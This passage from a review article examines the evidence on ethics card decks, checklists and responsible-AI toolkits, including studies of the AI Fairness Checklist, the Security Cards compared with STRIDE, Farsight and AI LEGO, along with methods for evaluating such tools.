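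Researchers can test whether a cue improves recognition. Boyd gave some machine learning engineers a datasheet, a document that describes a dataset's contents and origins, and they noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than engineers without one. But better recognition doesn't help anyone outside the team if the design decisions stay the same. Most of the studies in the review can't show whether recognition changes decisions, since 62 of the 108 covered only one of the three activities and just 16 covered all three. Participants typically read a short scenario and responded in a survey, and the most common measure of recognition was how many moral problems they named.

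Nearly all of these studies also treated ethical sensitivity as a fixed property of individuals. A nurse who fills in a survey alone doesn't have to tell a surgeon that he is about to make a mistake. The framework is useful for understanding the first step, noticing a problem, but it explains little about why someone who has noticed one might keep quiet.

### Protection for the person who speaks up

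A fixed list may help when team members don't voice their concerns. *AI Fairness Checklist*, by Madaio, Stark and colleagues, lists points for a team to consider as it develops an AI system. It includes a reminder that people belong to overlapping groups, so a team that considers women and older people separately may overlook harm to older women. The researchers developed the checklist through interviews and workshops with 48 people who worked on AI at 12 technology companies, and reported the results in 2020.

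Many of these practitioners depended on a few enthusiasts to raise fairness. One enthusiast felt like the "annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried about their careers. Participants thought that a formal checklist would let someone raise a concern without looking like a troublemaker, since they would only be following the process. It might also help teams make time for the concern. One participant explained that when a team has too much to do, it first drops whatever isn't part of an official process. Another recalled that teams at their company used to release products despite accessibility problems, but now hold the release until they have fixed the problems.

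If the participants are right, a checklist makes people more likely to raise a concern and managers more likely to make time for it, both of which are probably harder than noticing the concern. But the participants were judging a draft and storyboards of its use, and had not yet built anything with the checklist. Checklists have had mixed results in other professions. After hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen. In aviation, pilots sometimes skipped or combined items that seemed redundant and so missed critical actions.

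A direct test would compare what happens to people who have concerns, with and without a checklist. If those with a checklist still got worse performance reviews after speaking up, or still kept quiet, the checklist would not be protecting them. Its effect may depend heavily on whether team members already feel permitted to raise concerns. *Power and Play* (2024) examines this "licence to critique".

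The designers anticipated some ways a checklist can fail. They arranged the items by stage of development, so that teams could use them when they already pause, and avoided numerical targets that a team could game. They also expected teams to adapt the list. Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that general-purpose resources can lack the relevance or detail a team needs. However, a product manager will often be the one adapting the checklist, and a release date gives them a reason to leave out the awkward items.

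### Concerns that are not on the list

An official standard or list can also narrow discussion by making some concerns legitimate and so ruling out others, an effect called discursive closure. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, warn that practitioners may not recognise a problem as an ethical issue if it falls outside their toolkit. They compare this with industrial safety, where the sociologist Susan Silbey argues that organisations often ignore disasters that are neither sudden nor spectacular, such as slow oil leaks.

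Shilton and Anderson describe a similar case that involved no list. The Los Angeles laboratory showed cyclists prototypes of an app for planning and tracking routes. Few mentioned privacy, although the app would record where they lived and worked. The prototypes showed the app's screens but not how it would store the data or who might steal it, yet some developers concluded that its users didn't care about privacy. A team that goes through a deck with no card on data storage could make the same mistake, and might feel more certain than if it had never held the session.

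Closure affects both whether people notice concerns and whether they raise them, and it works through the same mechanism as the fairness checklist's protection. The company has approved the listed concerns in advance, so employees can raise them safely. Someone with an unlisted concern lacks that protection and may find it harder to be heard than before, because the team now has an agreed idea of what counts as ethics. Madaio worked on both the checklist and the toolkit analysis, so at least one researcher has taken both effects seriously.

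If a question list narrows a team's discussion, that is a loss only if the team would otherwise have had a more open one, and many teams had none. Researchers could test the objection by giving some teams a list and others a blank sheet of paper, then comparing how many concerns each group raises that are not on the list. If the teams with the list raised as many, the objection would fail. If they raised fewer, the list might still be worth using, because the teams with blank paper could have missed something more serious that was on it.

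Blank cards and open questions like Doteveryone's are the usual remedies for what a deck leaves out. A facilitator can also ask at the end what was missing. This is easy to do, but it only helps if someone is brave enough to answer.

### Who can give a concern time

Wong and colleagues also make a broader criticism, based on an analysis of 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies. They examined how the toolkits describe ethical work and who is supposed to do it. Most presented it as technical work on machine learning models, even when their authors acknowledged that fairness is a social problem too. Many recommended involving people outside the company but gave little guidance on how to find them or what influence they should have.

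The complaint about technical work applies more to software for measuring bias than to question cards. Only two of the toolkits took the form of cards, and Wong and colleagues name Consequence Scanning and Community Jury among the exceptions to the technical emphasis. Their point about power is a more serious problem for card decks. Many toolkit authors assumed that individual reflection or team discussion would lead to better decisions, but did not explain how. For example, the AI Ethics Cards from the design company IDEO encourage any team member to raise a "Pause flag" if something feels wrong. That is good advice, but whoever raises the flag also needs to know who has to stop work, for how long, and who decides when to start again. Wong and colleagues found only one toolkit, Design Ethically, with resources to help employees organise for more power at work.

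*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) explains why authority is such a difficult step, using the example of a robot that cares for elderly people. Society decides whether such robots are acceptable, a company's management decides whether to build one, and a project team decides what it should be able to do. The developers then decide how to build it. They may be able to protect patients' privacy by making sure the robot never stores video, but by then they have no say over whether a robot should replace a human carer.

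A card session among developers can therefore work well for a concern about stored video, which they can probably address themselves, but badly for one about the business model, which requires persuading someone who isn't in the room. Gogoll and colleagues think a developer who spots a serious problem of this second kind has a duty to check whether management overlooked it. That is a lot to ask of a junior employee, and a session that leaves her aware of harms she can't prevent may add to her moral stress, which is anxiety about whether she can meet her moral obligations.

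Wong and colleagues studied documents, so their analysis cannot show what happens when teams use the tools. A deck with no card about power may still lead to changes if the product manager attends the session and can schedule the work. Researchers could test this by tracking what happens after a session to concerns that need only a technical fix and to concerns that threaten revenue or a release date. If managers gave time to both kinds equally often, the criticism would be much weaker.

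Some tool designers have tried to bring power into the discussion. Becerra Sandoval, Figueredo de Santana and colleagues (2023) work at IBM, which mostly sells to other businesses and seldom meets the people its technology affects. Their *Responsible and Inclusive Technology Framework* has teams sort stakeholders into self, business and society, then look for conflicts between their incentives. This may help a team understand why a concern is likely to meet resistance, but it doesn't give the team any more authority. Wong and colleagues would go further, with toolkits that help employees map who holds power in their organisation, ask leaders for time and resources, and act together. If necessary, employees would do so through unions or walkouts, which companies are unlikely to suggest on their own cards.

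### Talk in place of action

The most damaging objection is that a session can replace the action it should lead to. Some participants in the fairness checklist study feared this. One remembered people who had worked through a security checklist and wrongly assumed their product was secure. Similarly, a postdoctoral researcher in the Los Angeles laboratory told Shilton it was a relief to have her there as an expert on ethical questions, partly because the rest of the team no longer had to think about them.

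Gogoll and colleagues similarly complain that when a code of ethics contains many abstract values, an engineer can pick whichever one suits her, or decide by gut feeling and look for a justification afterwards. They want teams to deliberate instead, because nobody can hand ethical thinking over to a checklist. This is an argument for question sessions over codes, but a team can deliberate sincerely for an hour, feel it has done its duty and go back to the original plan.

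The charge is that success at the early steps of the chain can lower the chances of success at the later ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a session raises the rates for noticing and speaking up from 60% to 80% each. The team then feels that it has dealt with ethics, so the rates for getting time and changing the product fall from 60% to 40% each. The team discusses more concerns than before, but only about 61 in 1,000 now reach the product, down from 78.

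Nobody has shown that this happens often, and people who have just discussed a harm may instead be more willing to spend time on it. Researchers could test this by comparing similar teams with and without sessions and counting the user research, tests and design changes that follow. Fewer of these in the teams with sessions would support the charge. Microsoft warns that Judgment Call does not replace user research, so its designers knew of the danger, but a busy team can easily ignore a warning. Doteveryone's log is a better safeguard because it leaves a record to check. To answer its critics, a company could publish how many of the tasks from last year's sessions it had finished.

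## Surveys of users and reviews of evaluations

Few designers seem to use design cards. Hsieh, Halperin and colleagues (2023), in *What is in the Cards*, surveyed 103 design practitioners, nearly all in Taiwan. Only 18 had used design cards in practice. Another 44 had heard of them, and 41 had not.

These figures cover design cards of every kind, so even fewer people have probably used a deck about ethics. When the researchers asked for the names of decks, respondents named only two, the IDEO Method Cards and the Bootleg Method Cards, which both teach design methods. About half of the reported uses were at design workshops, and 30% were in the workplace.

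Most of the 44 who knew of cards but had not used them said the cards did not suit their work or help with practical tasks. In nearly a fifth of the responses, people said it was unclear how to apply the cards, and in about another fifth they mentioned cost, including the time needed to find a suitable deck and learn to use it. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that many designers don't know what is available, and propose a searchable collection of decks. Better publicity might help, but some respondents may have judged correctly that cards would be no use to them. The survey did not ask anyone to try a deck, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

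Only 9% of the responses mentioned that the company or team did not customarily use cards. This seems low, given how much practitioners in the fairness checklist study cared about official processes. The reason may be that people who have never tried to introduce a deck have not yet had to ask a manager for time to use it.

More than half of the respondents had worked in design for two years or less, and the survey did not cover engineers. The rate of use could well differ among senior staff or in other countries.

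Hsieh and colleagues also classified 161 decks from 1952 to 2020. They put 37% in the category "Values in Practice", which includes the Envisioning Cards, and this share rose to 50% among decks from 2016 to 2020. They found that 81% of the decks support generating ideas, 14% support prototyping and only three decks support implementation. Most decks can therefore help a team notice a concern, but hardly any help it carry a decision through to the finished product. The researchers relied on the cards and descriptions of them, and did not try out every deck. A team can also use a deck meant for generating ideas later in a project.

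### Usability, efficacy and effectiveness

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined what evaluators of these tools had measured. Responsible-AI tools include bias-detection software, templates for documenting data, checklists and workshop guides.

They distinguish usability, which is how easily people can use a tool, from effectiveness, which is whether using it causes the intended change in real working conditions. Efficacy is whether a tool can produce that change under favourable test conditions. Suppose the makers of a deck test it on teams like the one in the invented round of Judgment Call, with its software for ranking job applicants. If the players understand the cards and finish within the hour, the deck is usable. If groups with the deck design a fairer ranking than groups without it, in a quiet room with a trained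 facilitator and no deadline, the deck has efficacy. Testing its effectiveness means checking months later whether companies that used it rank applicants more fairly than they otherwise would have. A deck could pass the first two tests and fail the third because a manager keeps postponing the work.

In late 2022, Berman and colleagues collected 243 tools, of which 145 fit their definition, and chose 27 of those for variety. Ten of the 27 were software toolkits and five were workshop guides, the type closest to a deck of question cards. The 37 publications about these tools mostly dealt with usability, usually through small qualitative studies. In three of them, the tool's developers reported only their own experience of using it.

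Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, at least three of them about workshop guides. Evaluators tried one guide in a classroom and another in a series of pilot workshops. The third publication based its claim of "societal impact" on the guide's effectiveness in helping people explore ethical considerations, which is a change only in what a team talks about.

Usability can conflict with effectiveness. Many evaluators checked whether a tool fitted into the way people already worked, but such tools exist because the usual way of working overlooks ethical problems. A deck that makes a team reconsider a feature two weeks before launch is inconvenient, and a usability study might rate it lower for that reason.

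Evaluators also tended to study one person at a time. In one study, each participant played the team's decision-maker and reviewed a notebook containing a colleague's analysis. This made the study manageable, but it removed the step where someone has to persuade a manager. Evaluators often described their tests as "realistic" or "real world" because the participants had the right job titles or the task used real data. They found many participants through their own professional networks, who may care more about responsible AI than the average engineer does, and this would make the tools look more effective than they are.

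Berman and colleagues chose tools for variety, so their counts don't represent the whole field, and companies may have done evaluations that they never published. But later reviews suggest that the problem is widespread. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, found validation for 82 of 226 tools, or 36%, counting even a hypothetical case study. The 82 include the fairness checklist, which practitioners had judged only as a draft. Of the validated tools, 60% address statistical modelling, but only 17% address the earliest stage of a project, when an organisation decides whether an AI system is worth building. Decks could be useful at that stage because teams have few tested alternatives.

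*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review, covering 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two included a controlled experiment.

The studies do describe progress at some companies. Fairness testing used to depend on individual enthusiasts or follow a public scandal, and more companies now have regular procedures and specialised staff. But practitioners in the United States and Britain often attributed their awareness of the subject to company policies and public debate, and those in Europe to regulation. This makes it harder to attribute improvements to a card deck. If a company introduces cards in the same year as a new policy and its products improve, the policy may have caused the improvement.

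### Ratings of a toolkit on video

Ratings are among the easiest evidence for a deck's makers to collect, and Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) began their evaluation with them in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values*. The researchers, at the University of Washington, built on the Envisioning Cards to make a toolkit for designers of AI products. It has a library of eight things AI can do, such as forecast or generate, and 24 Value–Harm Cards, of which 14 are about values a design should promote and 10 are about protecting people from harm. Designers place cards side by side to look for conflicts.

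In the first phase, 30 design professionals with recent experience of AI products watched one video about the library and another about the cards. They then rated both parts, and the toolkit as a whole, on scales from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| Rating | Library | Cards | Whole toolkit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 6.37 | 6.57 | – |
| Usefulness | 5.70 | 5.87 | 6.47 |
| Comprehensiveness | 5.73 | 6.33 | – |
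| Likelihood of adoption | – | – | 5.57 |

The cards scored significantly higher than the library for comprehensiveness, but the differences in clarity and usefulness could easily be due to chance. The most informative result may be that likelihood of adoption scored almost a full point lower than usefulness. Of the 30 designers, 26 hesitated because they would have to leave the software where they normally work together. The designers in Taiwan also had practical reasons not to use cards.

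The researchers also calculated correlations between the ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The toolkit's overall usefulness had a correlation of 0.39 with both the cards' usefulness and their comprehensiveness. Likelihood of adoption had a correlation of 0.38 with the toolkit's overall usefulness, 0.37 with the cards' usefulness and 0.33 with their comprehensiveness, though the 0.33 was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The library's ratings had no significant correlation with the toolkit's overall usefulness or with likelihood of adoption.

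Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues conclude that designers' interest depended on the cards' capacity to reshape ethical reasoning. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a correlation of 0.39, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation (0.39²). A simpler explanation is that people who liked the cards in the video also liked the toolkit they came from.

Ratings of a video cannot show that the cards change anything, because the viewers had not yet used them, had no concept of their own to revise, and were not compared with a group designing without the cards. Their scores were predictions of how useful the cards would be, and people can sincerely expect a tool to help and then find that it makes no difference. The researchers acknowledge this, saying that they drew no causal claims from the first phase alone. They think the high ratings probably reflect a sample of experienced designers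 who already worked with AI.

The survey was still useful for improving the toolkit. The first version had a seven-point slider on each card for scoring a design, and 21 of the 30 designers questioned these scores. One asked, "What's the difference between a 5 and a 6 on Trust?" The same question applies to the survey's own scales. The researchers removed the sliders and moved the toolkit to FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use. They also added a Value–Tension Map, a blank grid with one value on each axis where designers can place their ideas.

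### Twelve designers use the cards

In the second phase, 12 other designers used the revised toolkit in individual sessions of about 90 minutes. Each spent roughly half the session designing an AI product for a fictional brief on either student well-being or loneliness in cities, and then gave an interview.

One designer had sketched a feature that suggested a break whenever the AI detected stress. After placing the autonomy card next to the creativity support card, the designer realised that the feature took a choice away from the student and restructured the whole concept. Another had designed a personalised neighbourhood feed for every resident. The map led this designer to ask whether people who all see different neighbourhoods are really living together, and to add a feed that is the same for everyone. Eleven of the 12 designers came up with specific features only after working with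 the cards.

This is better evidence than the ratings because the researchers watched the designers change existing designs. But designers revise early sketches anyway, and without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how many of these revisions the cards caused. The briefs also asked for designs that centred on values such as autonomy and empathy, or inclusivity and trustworthiness, so the designers might have thought of some of the same problems without the cards.

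Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues report that designers who saw cards about harm in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 substantial revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who saw them later. They think this suggests that the timing of such prompts matters. It may, but designers who saw the cards early also had more time left to revise, and the researchers do not give the size of either group. The averages are also puzzling, because no group of 12 or fewer people can average 3.26 or 1.84 if each person makes a whole number of revisions. The researchers may have counted revisions differently, or there may be an error.

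The sessions come close to a test of efficacy, because participants were willing, had plenty of time and worked without a manager, but they lack the comparison that such a test needs. The products were also imaginary, so participants never had to defend their revisions in a planning meeting.

### Guidelines from a comparison of two decks

Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, compared two card decks in four online workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers, 16 of them students. The decks were Nokia's AI Design toolkit, with 20 cards, and AI Blindspots from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with seven. Two of the four authors worked at Nokia Bell Labs, though they removed the makers' names from the Nokia deck before the workshops.

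Participants first matched the Nokia cards to the 13 values in Friedman and colleagues' 2006 table. They agreed with the researchers on 17 of the 20 cards. Almost all of them struggled with "calmness" and "courtesy", which they didn't associate with AI ethics. Sadek and colleagues conclude that the values of value-sensitive design and responsible AI largely align, but the exercise shows only that the vocabularies overlap.

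Each participant then spent 30 minutes with each deck, working alone, to list what a team should do to make a fictional health chatbot responsible. The totals were:

| Order | Ideas with Nokia deck | Ideas with MIT deck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nokia deck first (8 people) | 84 | 35 |
| MIT deck first (9 people) | 69 | 42 |

Participants had more ideas with the Nokia deck whichever deck they used first, so practice or fatigue doesn't explain the difference. The number of cards may explain it, since the Nokia deck had more cards but produced fewer ideas per card (about eight, compared with 11 for the MIT deck). The Nokia deck also had an answer box for each question, which probably encouraged people to write something every time.

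From these results and the participants' comments, Sadek and colleagues drew up six guidelines for makers of toolkits:

- Use open-ended questions, so that people with different backgrounds can contribute.
- Include examples and case studies and name particular stakeholders, to increase empathy.
- Keep the content general and let people move back and forth, so that they can return to it throughout a project.
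- Respond to what users write, so that they can tell whether their answers are good enough.
- Produce a clear record that the whole team can use afterwards.
- Build human values into the recommendations, so that users have less to think about.

The advice about keeping a record has good support, since participants strongly appreciated being able to save their answers from the Nokia deck. The advice about collaboration has less support because everyone worked alone when listing ideas. Nine participants thought the Nokia deck would suit teams and the MIT deck would suit individuals, but they had discussed only the Nokia cards as a group, in the matching exercise.

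The guidelines also conflict with one another. All the participants liked the MIT deck's examples, but one suspected that a case study "pigeon-holed" people into a single way of seeing the problem. One participant noticed that the Nokia software offered praise no matter what anyone typed, and others wanted it to analyse their answers or code. The designers in the Washington study, however, wanted less automation, because scores and fixed steps got in the way of discussion. A deck may have trouble pleasing both the designers and the engineers on a mixed team.

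The last guideline is a strange one for value-sensitive design, which asks designers to think more about values, not less. It could still help with people who have no patience for the subject. One participant described a toolkit as an endless series of "have you considered this?" questions and answered "no, and I didn't have time to". A specific recommendation might be more useful to this person than another question.

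### Evaluation methods from education

Berman and colleagues recommend learning from education, where researchers have long studied whether new curricula work across very different schools. They suggest starting with a theory of change, a series of statements about how using a tool should lead to its goal. For a template that documents datasets, the theory might be that if a dataset's creators record its limits, and if engineers read the record before choosing data, then the engineers will use each dataset only for suitable tasks. Evaluators can test each step separately. For a card deck, the steps could run from noticing a concern to changing the product, and evaluators could count how many concerns get through each one.

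Evaluators need to compare teams that use the deck with similar teams that don't. Where they can't assign teams at random, they can use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose teams with a deck went from four ethical improvements a quarter to seven, while teams without one went from four to six. The first group gained three and the second gained two, so the estimated effect of the deck is one improvement a quarter. This subtracts the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new company policy. The method fails if the teams that chose the deck were already improving faster.

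In school studies, comparisons between groups also become less clear when pupils change classes partway through, and engineers change teams in much the same way. Narrow measures can mislead too, since a test score may reflect skill at taking tests more than learning. If a company judged a deck by the number of tasks it added to the backlog, teams could raise that number by adding trivial tasks. Berman and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed measures of success yet, and they suggest that people affected by AI systems should help decide what counts as success.

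Evaluators also face a trade-off between certainty about the cause and relevance to ordinary work. In a laboratory, researchers can assign people at random and control the task, but the result may not hold in a company. A long study of many teams at several companies is more relevant, but so much else changes during the study that the tool's effect is hard to isolate. When a full evaluation is impossible, Berman and colleagues suggest looking for conditions that predict effective use, such as a company's culture or its approach to risk.

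Most toolkit makers cannot afford studies of this kind. The US Department of Education runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which judges the quality of research on teaching programmes and publishes the results for schools and policymakers. The World Bank has funds for evaluating development projects. Berman and colleagues want similar support for responsible-AI tools, partly because technology companies have a financial interest in how their own tools perform.

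## Experiments and classroom trials

Controlled experiments on question cards are rare, but a few studies compare people who used different tools or test the same people before and after a session. The largest comes from computer security. Researchers there have an advantage over those who study ethics, because they can mark a team's answers against a list of threats to the system that experts drew up in advance.

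### The Security Cards

The Security Cards, from the University of Washington, help a team imagine who might attack its system, how, and with what results. Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018), in *Threat Modeling*, describe them as more of a brainstorming technique than a formal method, useful for finding unusual and complex attacks. The 42 cards form four suits, known as dimensions:

| Dimension | Cards | Examples of topics |
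| --- | --- | --- |
| Human impact | 9 | Personal data, emotional well-being, relationships, the biosphere |
| Adversary's motivations | 13 | Money, curiosity or boredom, politics, self-promotion |
| Adversary's resources | 11 | Expertise, inside knowledge, time, a future world |
| Adversary's methods | 9 | Physical attack, manipulation or coercion, attack cover-up |

The link with value-sensitive design is clearest in the human impact cards. Security engineers usually think about which data an attacker could read or which machine an attacker could stop. With these cards, they also consider how an attack would affect people's health or relationships, including those of people who never use the system. Each dimension has a card for unusual cases, such as "unusual motivations", which serves some of the same purpose as the blank cards in the Envisioning deck.

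Horowitz, Beling and colleagues (2017), in *Security Engineering*, applied the dimensions to a swarm of drones carrying emergency supplies to people in a flood. Under human impact, they ranked emotional well-being first, then physical well-being, since food and medicine would arrive late. They ranked relationships third, because a failed rescue could damage trust between residents and the authorities. They considered money the most likely motive, because a thief could sell both the cargo and the drones. The methods ranged from shooting down a drone to changing its destination.

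Before using the cards, the researchers had ranked the people who might join the brainstorming. They rated the drone designer, the pilot, a telecommunications expert and a threat modeller as highly valuable, and a local government official as less valuable because the official would know little about the drone's technology. Nobody who needed the supplies was on the list. The deck did not cause this omission, but it meant that the entries about emotional well-being were guesses.

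### The comparison with STRIDE and Persona non Grata

The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the Security Cards with two other ways of finding threats. Mead (2018) presents the main results in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*.

STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers invented in 1999, is the best known of the three. The name stands for six kinds of threat:

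- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or denying that one did something
- information disclosure
- denial of service, or making a system unavailable
- elevation of privilege, or gaining powers one should not have

The team draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, then goes through the categories for each part of the diagram, which in practice is a long checklist.

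In Persona non Grata, a method from DePaul University, the team invents attackers and works out how each one would misuse the system. Mead gives the example of Mike, a contractor who used to install radio-controlled sewage equipment. The town has turned him down for a job, so he plans to steal a control computer, release sewage into the rivers and make it look like a malfunction. Mike is based on a man who did much the same in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. The exercise is similar to writing a review in Judgment Call, since both begin with a particular person and what that person wants.

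More than 250 people took part in the comparison, from beginners to professionals. DePaul, the University of Washington and the University of Utah taught them the methods (Software Engineering Institute, 2016, *Cyber Threat Modeling*). The participants worked in teams on two small systems of a kind common in the US military, one for drones and one for aircraft maintenance data. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then did the same with another method and the other system. The researchers compared the teams' reports with an analysis by experts, and counted the types of threat each team found, the types it missed and its false positives, which are reported threats that are not real.

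| Method | Teams in the results | Range of threats | Agreement between teams | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STRIDE | 13 | Depended on the team's background | Low | Few |
| Security Cards | 23 | Almost all types, across all teams | Low | Many |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | A limited set of types | High | Fewer |

The cards' main success was the range of threats that the 23 teams found collectively. Each team found only some of them, and which ones varied a great deal between teams. Mead reports that no method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats.

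These results are compatible because many teams with different partial lists can together cover nearly every threat. If each team has a 10% chance of finding a particular threat, the chance that at least one of 23 teams finds it is 91% (1 − 0.9²³). With 13 teams, the number that used STRIDE, the chance is 75%. The cards' apparent breadth may therefore be partly due to the larger number of teams that used them.

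A company usually has one team, which still has a 10% chance of finding this threat. If it has enough people, it could hold separate sessions with two teams and combine their lists. This should help more with the Security Cards than with Persona non Grata, because two teams that invent attackers will probably list much the same threats.

### False alarms and real finds

Teams using the cards also reported many types of threat that the experts had not listed. The institute thought this made sense because the cards encourage people to look for unusual scenarios. Mead says that such reports may be false positives or just unusual.

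Two invented reports about the aircraft maintenance system illustrate the difference. One team draws the card "a future world" and suggests that an attacker could use a computer nobody has built yet to read this week's repair schedule. This is a false alarm, because the schedule will be worthless by the time anyone builds the computer. Another team draws "relationships" and imagines a mechanic who is angry with a pilot and reports every trivial fault in her aircraft so that it spends most of the month on the ground. All his reports are true, and he uses the system as its designers intended. This misuse is already possible, but experts looking for break-ins might well leave it off their list.

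If researchers score answers only by the experts' list, both reports count against the cards. To tell the two reports apart, someone has to check whether a plausible attacker could carry out each attack and how much harm it would do. Ideally, this person would not know which method the team had used. The work takes time, and a team that spends a morning ruling out imaginary computers may be less willing to use the cards again.

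This problem is harder in studies of ethics decks because there is usually no expert list. The easiest measure is the number of concerns a group raises, but a group can increase that number by including far-fetched ones.

The comparison also bears on the objection by Wong and colleagues that a toolkit can narrow what people treat as a problem. Teams using STRIDE's fixed categories reported few false positives, while teams using the more open cards reported many. Some types of threat never came up with some methods. These results are roughly what one would expect if lists narrow a discussion. But no team worked without a method, so the cards may have widened the discussion rather than STRIDE narrowing it.

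### An attempt to combine the methods

The institute then developed a hybrid method. People from at least three groups (users or buyers, engineers, and security experts) read some cards from each dimension and brainstorm threats, including ones that sound unlikely. They describe who might carry out each threat, then drop any attacker who is implausible or has no realistic way to attack. For the remaining threats, they record the target, the attacker's purpose, and the likely result and its severity, then move on to a formal risk assessment.

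Horowitz and colleagues intended the cards to generate many ideas and Persona non Grata to weed out the poor ones. Because the second step might also discard good ideas, they suggested counting how many ideas a group produces and how many it drops, then comparing the dropped ones with a reference list of real threats. Makers of ethics decks could use the same measure to check whether a group that votes on its concerns keeps the right ones.

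There is little evidence so far for the hybrid method. The researchers tried it on the drone scenario, and the institute later applied it to a real, medium-sized project. Mead reports in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (2021) that the institute tailored the method to the project managers' interests and could not draw more general conclusions from the case.

The original comparison has limits too. Many of the participants were students. Two of the three universities that taught the methods had also invented one of them, and instructors may well teach their own university's method with more skill or enthusiasm. STRIDE works best a little later in development, once a team can draw its data flows, so testing it on an early design may have put it at a disadvantage. The institute called this "just one study" and wanted the results replicated before making strong claims. Shevchenko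 and colleagues add that industry rarely uses the Security Cards.

Even so, this is unusually good evidence that the choice of prompt affects what a group notices. The teams did not redesign the drones or the maintenance system, so it is unknown how many of the threats they identified would have led to a change.

### Farsight

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested software that brings up possible harms while a person is building an AI application, whereas a card deck is used only when someone calls a meeting. They focused on people who make applications by writing prompts for a large language model, many of whom are designers, writers or lawyers with no training in computer science. They thought resources such as the Envisioning Cards might not fit easily into this kind of work.

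When someone writes a prompt, for example for an English-to-French translator, Farsight displays a symbol beside the prompt to indicate possible risks. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with news reports of related AI failures, along with uses and harms that a language model has generated for that prompt. Another click opens a diagram that branches from uses to stakeholders and from stakeholders to harms. The user can edit any branch, add new ones or have the model suggest more.

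The researchers first interviewed ten Google employees who had experience writing prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms when writing prompts, but none of the other six did. The sample is small and comes from one company, but the result suggests that people outside the field have difficulty noticing potential harms.

The ten participants also rated ideas for the tool, from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful". Adding or editing possible uses of their own application averaged 4.2, and having AI suggest uses averaged 4.1. News of related AI incidents averaged 3.3, and news of the latest AI incidents only 2.4. Cautionary tales about other people's products may be less useful than the makers of card decks hope, though some of the rated ideas were only sketches at the time.

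Forty-two people who build AI applications took part in the main study. After using Farsight, they were better able to identify the harms of a prompt on their own, and they rated the tool more useful and usable than existing resources. They also said it encouraged them to think about an application's users and to look beyond its immediate harms.

People's improvement at finding harms on their own is the most relevant result for question cards. If people find more harms only while software is suggesting them, they may go back to their old habits once it is off. Similarly, a team with a deck will make most of its decisions without the cards out. The study supports the idea that prompts can teach people what to look for, but a later test would have to measure how long the learning lasts.

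Farsight does not help users reduce the harms it brings up. It also tailors its suggestions to each user's prompt, which printed cards cannot do, so users might learn less from a deck.

### AI LEGO

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI LEGO*, studied a problem that comes up when a team divides the work. The product manager or designer who has to spot what might go wrong with an AI system often doesn't understand the developer's plan for it. Their web tool has the developer describe each stage of the system in a separate block, from defining the problem to collecting feedback. The reviewer then works through a structured set of questions for each block, such as "Can you think of ways the training process might go wrong?"

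The full version of the tool also has personas, which are imagined stakeholders. The reviewer describes a person, such as a teenage film enthusiast, or has GPT-4 invent one. The model then simulates that person's reaction to the plan.

The researchers recruited 18 practitioners in the United States and put them at random into six teams of a developer, a product manager and a designer. Each developer wrote three plans for fictional products based on real AI failures. The product manager and the designer then reviewed the plans separately. Every participant worked under three conditions, and the order varied between teams:

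- *Google Docs*: the developer wrote the plan in an ordinary shared document, and the reviewers had a table based on Harms Modeling, the Microsoft framework.
- *AI LEGO Lite*: the developer used the blocks, and the reviewers had the questions for each stage.
- *AI LEGO Full*: the developer used the blocks, and the reviewers had both the questions and the personas.

Reviewers spent about 15 minutes on each plan and stopped when they ran out of ideas. Two of the researchers then rated how likely and how severe each harm was, on four-point scales, without knowing which tool the reviewer had used.

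| Condition | Average number of harms per reviewer | Median likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Docs with Harms Modeling | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO Lite | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO Full | 5.6 | 3.25 |

Reviewers found nearly three times as many harms with the full version of AI LEGO as with Google Docs. All three differences in number were statistically significant, though the two smaller ones only modestly so (p = 0.03 and p = 0.04). The harms found with either version of AI LEGO were also more likely to occur than those found with Google Docs, so the increase did not come from far-fetched ideas, as it may have with the Security Cards. Severity did not differ significantly.

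The quality ratings need some caution. Before the two raters discussed their differences, their agreement scores were 0.64 for likelihood and 0.51 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were also judging the results of their own tool, although hiding the conditions from them should have limited any bias. A group of stakeholders might have rated the same harms differently.

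The comparison with Google Docs mixes two effects, because AI LEGO gave reviewers both better questions and clearer plans to read. One developer reported having "no clue of what to describe" in Google Docs, and five of the 12 reviewers complained of unclear jargon in those plans. The rise from 1.9 to 3.7 harms may therefore be due as much to the clearer plans as to the better questions. A team that gets little from its cards may benefit from checking whether everyone involved understands the product.

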